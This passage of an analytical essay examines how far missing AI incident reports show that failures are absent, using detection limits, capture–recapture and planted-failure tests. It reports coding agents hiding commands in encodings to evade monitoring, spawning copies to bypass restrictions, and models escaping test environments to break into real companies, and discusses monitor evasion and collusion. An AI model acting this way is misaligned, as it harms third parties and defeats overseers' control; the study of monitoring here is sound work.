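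Let v be the chance that the type is visible at all, and c the capture probability for each failure if it is. For n failures,

chance of silence = (1 − v) + v × e^(−n × c × F)

The second term shrinks as failures accumulate, but the first does not. If v is 5%, the chance of silence is at least 95% whether there have been 300 failures or 3 million. No number of failures would bring it down to 5%, the level used in the rule of three.

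| Chance that the type is visible (v) | Failures compatible with silence, if c = 1% and F = 1 | Lowest belief that silence can lead to, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | zero |
| 99% | about 320 | 0.2% |
| 96% | about 460 | 1% |
| 95% | no bound | 1.2% |
| 50% | no bound | 11% |
| 5% | no bound | 19% |

To get a 95% bound, an analyst therefore needs to be more than 95% sure that a type of failure is visible. In the Bayesian column, an analyst who is only 50% sure can still lower a belief from 20% to 11%, but no amount of traffic will lower it further.

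The best evidence that a type of failure can be recorded is a past record of the same type from the same kind of source. The AIID has entries on chatbots and self-harm, so failures of that type can reach it, however rarely. If it has no entry for an assistant that gives bank staff slightly wrong figures, the reader cannot tell whether this never happens or is never reported. The distinction matters most for new kinds of misbehaviour, which by definition have no earlier records. Claude Opus 4.6 rated an agent's lookup of a solution as routine, so it would have flagged nothing even if a thousand agents had done the same.

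### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Philosophers and scientists have argued for more than a century about whether a lack of evidence for something counts as evidence against it. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard. The paper was part of a dispute about foreign boulders scattered over England. Henry Howorth thought that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and he asked where the glacier that supposedly carried them had left its moraine, the heap of debris at a glacier's front edge. Sheppard replied that a missing moraine would not disprove the glacier, and he credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

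Two years later Bell argued the other way. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered the land in question. Bell objected that so large a sea would have left traces in countless places, and there were very few. So although Bell is credited with the slogan, he was willing to infer absence where he had good reason to expect evidence.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives a general argument against the slogan. Suppose you look for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and find none. If tracks are more likely when a bear has visited than when it has not, then by Bayes' theorem finding none lowers the probability of a visit, for any starting belief short of certainty. You should not necessarily conclude that there was no bear, since the drop may be tiny and other evidence may point the other way.

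Stephens attaches conditions, and each of them can fail for AI incidents:

- Somebody has to have looked. If nobody checks the snow, finding no tracks is equally likely with or without a bear. An incident database with no contributors who read Portuguese has not looked for failures reported only in Portuguese.
- The evidence has to be more likely if the hypothesis is true. A friend who always covers up bear tracks destroys that link. After xAI deleted Grok's antisemitic posts, their absence from the account was no evidence that Grok had not written them.
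- The reasoner has to use everything relevant that they know, including the existence of the friend.

A lack of reports can itself be evidence of a failure. A developer who normally gets 100 complaints a day and one day gets none should suspect that the complaint form is broken. An update that broke both the assistant and the form would produce the same record.

Brewer reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober accepts the Bayesian point against the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but thinks the slogan survives because the absence often makes too little difference to matter. When evidence is hard to find in any case, failing to find it should barely change what people believe, and they treat that small change as no change. Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View and finds it incomplete. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began, and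 some infer a late start from the absence of certain rocks in older layers, even though rocks that old rarely survive. Brewer defends the inference because it makes researchers examine their assumptions, such as whether erosion would have destroyed every type of rock equally.

That is a reason to investigate, though, more than a reason to believe. The two views are compatible if one guides investigation and the other guides belief. For an incident record, the Probabilistic View gives the size of the update. At c = 0.1%, the engineer's belief falls from 20% to 17%, so the slogan is approximately right. At c = 1%, it falls to 4%, and the slogan is badly wrong. Once there is a figure for c, only that figure is left to dispute. Brewer's approach is useful when there is no figure. An analyst can provisionally assume that no reports means no failures, then list the checkable conditions this assumption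 depends on: the logs still exist, the type of failure is within the database's scope, and the people affected had somewhere to report it.

One of the geologists' arguments can fail when applied to incident databases. Robert Stern reasons that if rocks from an earlier and a later period have survived, rocks from the period between would have survived too, so a gap in the middle is a real absence. By the same reasoning, a database that recorded self-driving incidents in March and May was presumably working in April, so an April with no entries would mean no incidents. But California received collision reports even in months when the AIID had no entry. The entries on either side showed that the AIID could record this type of incident, but not that c was high enough for an empty month to be evidence that none occurred.

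### The limits of failure-free running

Software engineers had faced the same problem with aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask what a long test without a failure can establish about a system that must almost never fail. The most quoted requirement for a civil airliner was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

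They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, as in a Poisson process, and start from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After a test of t₀ hours with no failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. A test would have to last a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to show an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure.

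A strong prior can shorten the test, but then almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one example, the observer has to start with a 45.8% belief that the program will last that long, and the test raises this to 50%. In another, the test raises it from 49.9% to 50%.

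An AI service gets through trials much faster than an aircraft does. The assistant in the running example reaches a billion conversations in 100 days, so perfect checks of every conversation could quickly support a demanding claim. Incident records don't come from checks like that. For a database with no reports, the formula gives an even chance that the next billion conversations will also leave no record. This is not the chance that they will be free of failures, which depends on c.

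The formula also assumes that the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage has no upper limit. Engineers need another long failure-free run before they can trust that a repaired program is even as good as it was before. AI developers change their systems often, so a lack of reports from before an update is relevant to the new version only if it resembles the old one.

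A run of good updates offers some reassurance, but less than it might seem to. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If all success rates were equally plausible at the start, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). By this formula, after 10 updates without a serious fault, the chance of a serious fault in the next is 1/12, or about 8%. They regard even this as optimistic, because it treats each new project as similar to the old ones. For AI updates, "without a serious fault" also usually means only that nobody recorded one.

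Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. But as tests grow, they write, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is right, can be trusted. For an AI system under automated monitoring, the oracle is often another AI model.

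### OpenAI's coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, gives an unusually large example. A monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the AI agents that OpenAI's staff use to write code. It reads everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported that monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had found no case in the highest severity category over tens of millions of trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task).

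A cautious reading of "tens of millions" is 10 million. Alerts arrive quickly, so F is close to 1 and the capture probability is roughly the monitor's sensitivity. The rule of three then gives the following bounds for the monitored traffic.

| Sensitivity to the most severe cases | Cases compatible with finding none | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 80% | about 4 | 1 in 2.7 million |
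| 10% | 30 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0% | any number | no bound |

Even at 10%, the result would be impressive by the standards of public incident records. Someone looked at nearly everything these agents did, which removes most of the stages at which other failures are lost.

The unmonitored 0.1% of trajectories can matter more than its size suggests. If 10 million trajectories made up 99.9% of the total, about 10,000 went unmonitored. OpenAI attributes the gap mainly to bespoke and local setups. The gap makes almost no difference if agents behave the same way there as elsewhere. If they behave differently, the lack of reports is compatible with any number of severe cases among those 10,000, but with at most perhaps 3 or 4 among the 10 million that were monitored.

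#### How sensitive the monitor is

The monitor works for some kinds of misbehaviour. It caught agents disguising commands in a text encoding to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and inserting instructions meant to manipulate the user. OpenAI attributes this to its models, which can be too eager to finish a task when a restriction is in the way. OpenAI had detected no real case of sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability).

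The cases the monitor caught are weak evidence of how well it detects the kinds it missed. An agent in a hurry tends to leave its workaround in plain view. A scheming agent would try to hide its purpose, and the monitor might therefore miss every instance. Tens of millions of trajectories would then be no more informative than a few thousand. This is a particular concern when the monitor and the agents are similar models, since a monitor with the same aims might deliberately not report them. OpenAI's researchers say they checked each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, which helps to the extent that those models have different blind spots.

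OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. This comparison does test for misses, but the rule of three limits what it can show. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had missed none, its miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as about 10%.

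The check is biased, however, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose half of all misbehaviour is obvious and half is subtle, and the monitor catches all of the obvious cases and a tenth of the subtle ones. If employees notice only the obvious cases, the monitor will appear to catch everything, but its true sensitivity is 55%. If neither employees nor the monitor can recognise a kind of misbehaviour, both will report no cases, and they will agree completely.

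Deliberately planted attacks, especially ones designed to evade the monitor, would be a harder test. The researchers answer that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that for now its written reasoning would probably reveal it. They still call testing the monitor against evasion a high priority. Their argument is plausible for current models, but the bound then also depends on the assumption that models' reasoning stays readable and honest.

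#### Where the bound applies

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that engineers had no way to use a figure from one environment to estimate reliability in another. OpenAI's bound covers its own employees' coding agents, with the tools, tasks and restrictions they had up to March 2026. Customers use the models for other work, with less monitoring, and later models may behave differently.

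The March figures cover agents writing code for employees. The agents that posted on the German wiki from May and the one that broke into the Medicare portal in June were in training or under test, so neither episode contradicts those figures. But if "tens of millions of trajectories, none at the highest severity" had been a claim about OpenAI's agents in general, it would have been wrong within about three months.

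## Measuring how much a record misses

An upper bound on the number of failures behind an empty record is only as reliable as the estimate of the capture probability, c, used to calculate it. Measuring c requires evidence from outside the record: a second list of the same incidents, a known number of planted failures, stored logs to search again, or a more complete count of the same harm.

### Comparing two lists

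Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and fishing again later. If 60% of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably took about 60% of the fish. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to lists of incidents:

total ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 24 appear on both. List A includes 24 of B's 40, or 60%, so its 60 incidents should be about 60% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together hold 76, so about 24 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 20 either way.

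The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories break this assumption. Suppose there really are 100 incidents, half of them prominent and half obscure, and both lists favour the prominent ones:

| Incidents | Real number | On list A | On list B | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 50 | 45 | 35 | 31.5 |
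| Obscure | 50 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 33 |

The lists are the same length as before, but the overlap has grown from 24 to 33, so the estimate falls to 73. Together the two lists hold 67 incidents, so an analyst would conclude that they missed 6 when they actually missed 33.

Capture–recapture estimates only the number of incidents that the lists could have caught. If another 900 incidents never reached a newspaper, a court or anyone else who might submit them, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 73.

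Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to recognise 8 of the original 24 shared incidents, the overlap drops to 16 and the estimate rises to 150. This could easily happen with AI incidents. The three entries for the German wiki case, two in the OECD's monitor and one in the AIID, give three different years, so a program that matched entries by date would count three separate incidents.

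A third list helps account for dependence between lists. Two lists produce three observable groups (only A, only B, both), and the calculation uses all three, leaving no data to test whether the lists are independent. Three lists produce seven groups, enough to allow for dependence between each pair, though the analyst still has to make an assumption about how all three are related. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites a study that used three sources, including US Medicare data, to estimate how many patients a cancer registry had missed. The method suits health registries better than news databases because insurance claims and laboratory results are created for different reasons.

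Even when several reporting systems are combined, the incidents that none of them recorded are still missing. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) gives each incident a row of ones and zeros showing which systems recorded it. An incident that every system missed would have a row of zeros, but no such rows appear in the data, so a model has to estimate how many there would be. Because the aim is to estimate deaths as well as incidents, the model also has to estimate how many people died in each unseen incident. AI incident databases pose the same difficulty, since one entry may represent a single conversation or thousands.

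Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on capture–recapture when they borrow principles from epidemiology, but they don't attempt an estimate. They also say that the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same sources, which would make such an estimate too low.

The overlap between the lists is harder to find than their lengths. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 incidents in the AIID on 5 May 2024 and 905 in AIAAIC, another public collection open to contributions from anyone. The estimated total would be about 990 if 600 incidents were on both lists, and about 3,000 if 200 were. AIAAIC also accepts controversies, such as complaints about the data a company used to train its model, and many of these would not qualify for the AIID. An analyst would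 have to remove those that don't before making the estimate, or they would count as incidents that the AIID had missed.

Mengesha and colleagues' search for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm shows how far such an estimate could fall below the number of failures. Of the 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, six were about individual people, three reported safety tests and three described patterns. The OECD's monitor had three cases about individuals. If all three were also among the AIID's six, the estimated total would be 6, and if only one was, it would be 18. The same paper estimates that about 4 million conversations with US users went wrong in this way in 2025, so either total might be a fair estimate of the newsworthy cases but would be useless for estimating failures.

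### Planting failures of a known number

A developer can measure its monitoring directly by inserting failures and counting how many come out at the other end. If the monitoring finds 20 out of 20, its sensitivity, q, might still be below 100%. The chance of finding all 20 is q^20, and setting this to 5% gives the lowest sensitivity worth considering:

q = 0.05^(1/20) = 86%

This is the exact version of the rule of three, applied to misses.

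| Planted | Found | Sensitivity is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 37% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

The result holds only for failures like the planted ones, and it gives no bound for types that nobody planted. If the 20 planted failures consist of five invented quotations, five wrong sums, five leaked addresses and five insults, each type has only five trials, and the bound for each is 55%.

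What the test measures depends on where the developer plants the failures. Failures planted in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers, while those planted among sampled conversations also test the classifier. Planting failures in live traffic would test the whole process, including whether the system logs the conversation, but a 0.1% sample has a 98% chance of containing none of 20 planted failures. Testing the stages separately is more practical. The developer can plant 20 failures in the sample to measure sensitivity and another 20 in live traffic to check whether they reach the logs, then multiply the two results by the known sampling rate. Reviewers should not know which cases are planted, since people read more carefully when they expect a test.

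Old incidents can serve as test cases for new monitors. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught three cases, described below, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The cyber classifiers that ship with one of its models would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the break-in as simulated.

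With only three cases, catching all of them puts sensitivity above 37%, and catching two puts it above only 14%. Anthropic also built some of these monitors after it knew about the incidents, so the replays probably overstate how well they work. The miss is more informative than the catches because it identifies a kind of failure to plant more often, one in which the model's own account of events is wrong.

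Planting test incidents works less well for public databases, because researchers shouldn't feed invented incidents to newspapers to see which ones reach the AIID. A researcher could submit real incidents from court files and count how many the editors accept, but that would test only the last stages of the process.

Researchers can test a method of estimating missing records by hiding some known ones. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) does this for road crashes involving animals, which police forms often fail to identify as such. A model estimates the true share of these crashes from other crash features, and under-reporting is the estimated share minus the recorded share. To validate the method, the researchers relabel 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal crashes as something else and compare the estimate with the gap they created. For example,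 if 10% of crashes involve animals and half of those are relabelled, the record shows 5% and the method should estimate a gap of 5 percentage points. The researchers also check whether the model can identify the individual hidden crashes.

An AI incident database could run the same test on its own entries, but success would be only partly reassuring. Crashes relabelled at random resemble the ones that kept their label, while incidents missing from a real record are probably missing because they differ from the recorded ones.

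### Searching stored logs again

A developer that has kept its logs can search them again for incidents its monitoring missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a search. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic published all three on 30 July.

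In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside security company, built the environments. A misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude they were not. In one case the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs.

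Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. But the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. They could find it only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of this incident to 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

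The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

Google learned from outside the company that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by the same vendor, Irregular. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the breaches involving all four developers were part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably prompted the others, though neither company has said so. Google confirmed the breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal*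 reported on them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had felt that they did not require public disclosure.

| | Anthropic, first search | Anthropic, wider search | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | OpenAI's disclosure | Discovery of the fourth incident | Notice from Irregular |
| Amount reviewed | 141,006 runs | 481 million transcripts scanned, 9.2 million reviewed | No public figure found |
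| Result | 3 incidents | The 4 known incidents, no new ones | 3 breaches |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Made public | 30 July | 9 September | September |

None of these discoveries started with the companies' routine monitoring. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the first Claude incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. PyPI, the Python package registry, removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but apparently nobody there traced it to an AI model. OpenAI, too, found the Medicare breach by searching its logs.

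Routine monitoring caught none of the four known incidents, but this does not show that its capture probability, c, was zero. If c were 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of missing all four. The four incidents also shared one vendor and one kind of misconfiguration, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated incidents would be.

The wider search has a sensitivity of its own. It found four out of four known incidents, which puts its sensitivity above 47%. At that level, it could have missed four more incidents and still had an 8% chance of finding none of them. Even this supposes that any others resembled the known ones. The first scan could not pass on a transcript that showed no recognisable sign of internet access, and Claude, which did the second review, may share some blind spots with the models under review. (The search also looked for severe cases, so milder ones may be there.)

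Using all 481 million transcripts as exposure in the formula would understate the failure rate. Exposure counts only occasions on which the failure could have occurred, and many of the transcripts came from work where a model had no internet access and no instruction to attack anything. Dividing the seven runs by 481 million gives a rate of 1 in 69 million, which makes the tests look about 3,000 times safer than 1 in 23,500 does. The rate of 1 in 23,500 is more useful but still inexact, because the count of 141,006 runs behind it excludes the batch that contained the fourth incident.

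### Comparing voluntary reports with a fuller count

Medical researchers have the most experience measuring what voluntary reporting misses. Doctors in many countries can report suspected drug reactions to a regulator. To find out how many go unreported, researchers count reactions another way, such as by following patients closely or going through hospital records, and check how many of these doctors had reported.

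Hazell and Shakir collected 37 such studies in their 2006 review *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. This puts the median c at 6%, with the middle half between 2% and 18%. At the median, about 50 reactions would have to occur for a regulator to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Across the middle half, that number ranges from about 15 to 150. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85%.

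Newer work suggests that a single figure is a poor summary even within one reporting system. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared reports submitted to VAERS, the US system for recording reactions to vaccines, with rates from a network of health records. VAERS received reports of between 13% and 76% of the expected cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the range was 12% to 64%.

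Applying the 94% to AI would be a mistake, and would probably overstate the share of failures that get recorded. With c at 6%, the 300 failures in the running example would produce 18 records on average, and the chance of having no records would be about 1 in 66 million. Anyone who accepted that estimate would take the absence of records in the AIID as proof that the fault never happened.

The drug figure measures reporting by doctors, who have training, a form to fill in and an authority to send it to. It is based on reactions that researchers identified, so it leaves out those that nobody recognised. Fluent wrong answers from AI systems often go unreported because nobody recognises them as wrong. A drug also stays the same from month to month, and prescriptions give at least a rough idea of exposure, whereas AI developers change their models often and seldom publish how many people used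 each version.

The capture probability for AI failures also changes from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues' figures for chatbots and self-harm imply 2 entries for an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 for 4 million in 2025, so entries per million conversations rose from 0.8 to 3. They argue that comparing two periods can cancel out a reporting bias, which is true if the bias stays the same. Here the entries grew sixfold while the estimated failures grew by two thirds, so a reader who inferred the trend from the entries would have greatly overestimated the increase.

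There are few fuller counts to check AI incident records against. California's collision reports are the best example, and they cover only self-driving cars in one state. Some comparisons use a second list that is also incomplete, such as the company filings in *Whose Risks Count*. Those filings leave out OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC but is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

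When no fuller count exists, an analyst can ask experts for a range. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This seems right for most chatbot failures. If c is between 0.001% and 1%, the detection limit is between 300 and 300,000 failures, which would barely help a regulator decide whether to act.

### What outsiders need to compute a limit

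*The Agent Incident Registry* warns that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail, because it samples public disclosures instead of agents' runs. One independent research site supplies its largest block of records, and hardly anyone reports a safeguard that worked. More entries would not fix this. A reader can compute a detection limit only if the people who hold the logs publish some figures about how they looked:

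| What to publish | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exposure: uses in which the failure could have occurred, by date and version | Turns a number of failures into a rate |
| Coverage: the share inspected, and which traffic is excluded | Gives the sampling rate, and shows where no bound applies |
| Sensitivity: how many failures were planted, of what kinds, and how many were found | Separates "none found" from "none there" |
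| Dates of failure and discovery, for each confirmed case | Gives the completeness curve, F(t) |
| Log retention | Shows how far back a later search could reach |

The date of publication belongs there as well if the reader is using a public database.

Suppose that the developer in the running example published the following: 30 million conversations in three days, 40% of them open to inspection, 0.1% of those inspected, 20 of 20 planted failures found, reviews complete, no real failure confirmed. An outsider can work out that the developer inspected 12,000 conversations with a sensitivity of at least 86%. The upper bound is 3 / (12,000 × 0.86), or about 1 failure in 3,400 conversations, which allows some 8,700 failures in the three days. This is a weak result, and a reader could see that it was. "We found no failures" would have sounded a good deal better. (Both the 86% and the 3 carry a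 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%. The figure also supposes that the other 60% of conversations fail equally often.)

Existing reporting rules don't require this. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting, so they propose guidelines and a template. They also want developers to record the circumstances of an incident, such as changes made after release and the permissions an agent had. Some of this may not be feasible, because the company that deploys a model cannot always see everything a user gave it, and keeping more user data raises privacy concerns.

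The trade-offs of lowering the limit depend on which factor the developer improves. The next table starts from the same 40% and 0.1%, with a sensitivity of 80%, and changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Failures needed for a 95% chance of detection | Conversations scored | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,400 | 4,000 a day | – |
| Sensitivity from 80% to 95% | 7,900 | 4,000 a day | A better classifier, perhaps more false flags |
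| Traffic open to inspection from 40% to 80% | 4,700 | 8,000 a day | Users' privacy |
| Sampling rate from 0.1% to 1% | 940 | 40,000 a day | Computing and human review |
| One search of 10% of the stored conversations open to inspection | 94 | 1.2 million, once | Storage, privacy and a reason to search |

A classifier that already catches 80% of failures has little room to improve, so planting failures is mainly useful for checking whether the 80% is true. If the true figure were 8%, the detection limit would be 94,000, and repairing the classifier would become the easiest improvement on the list. The sampling rate has far more room to increase, but a sample ten times as large would give people ten times as many false flags to read.

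Sampling 1% of conversations every day means scoring 14.6 million a year, while a single search of the stored logs from the three bad days scores 1.2 million and would detect a fault a tenth the size. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the search would produce about 1,200 false flags, which a small team could review in a few days. But someone has to suspect those three days first. Anthropic had the logs of its April incident all along and searched them only after a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to.

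Waiting for late reports costs little money, but if the fault is still active, users remain exposed to it during the wait. On the delay curve for autonomous vehicles, waiting a year instead of 30 days raises completeness from 59% to 88% and lowers the detection limit by a third.

These improvements help a public record only if developers disclose what they find, and disclosure carries legal risk. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that documents harm its AI has done may be creating evidence for plaintiffs, since courts can order it to hand the documents over. He cites a March 2026 jury decision that held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That should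 make products safer, but it would leave c for the public record unchanged. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where sharing data is already normal and the politics are easier.

Most of the figures in the list above describe monitoring rather than harm, so a developer could publish exposure, coverage, sensitivity and retention without admitting to any incident. Publishing them should carry less legal risk than publishing a detailed account of someone's injury, though a plaintiff could still cite the fact that a company knowingly inspected only 1 conversation in 2,500.
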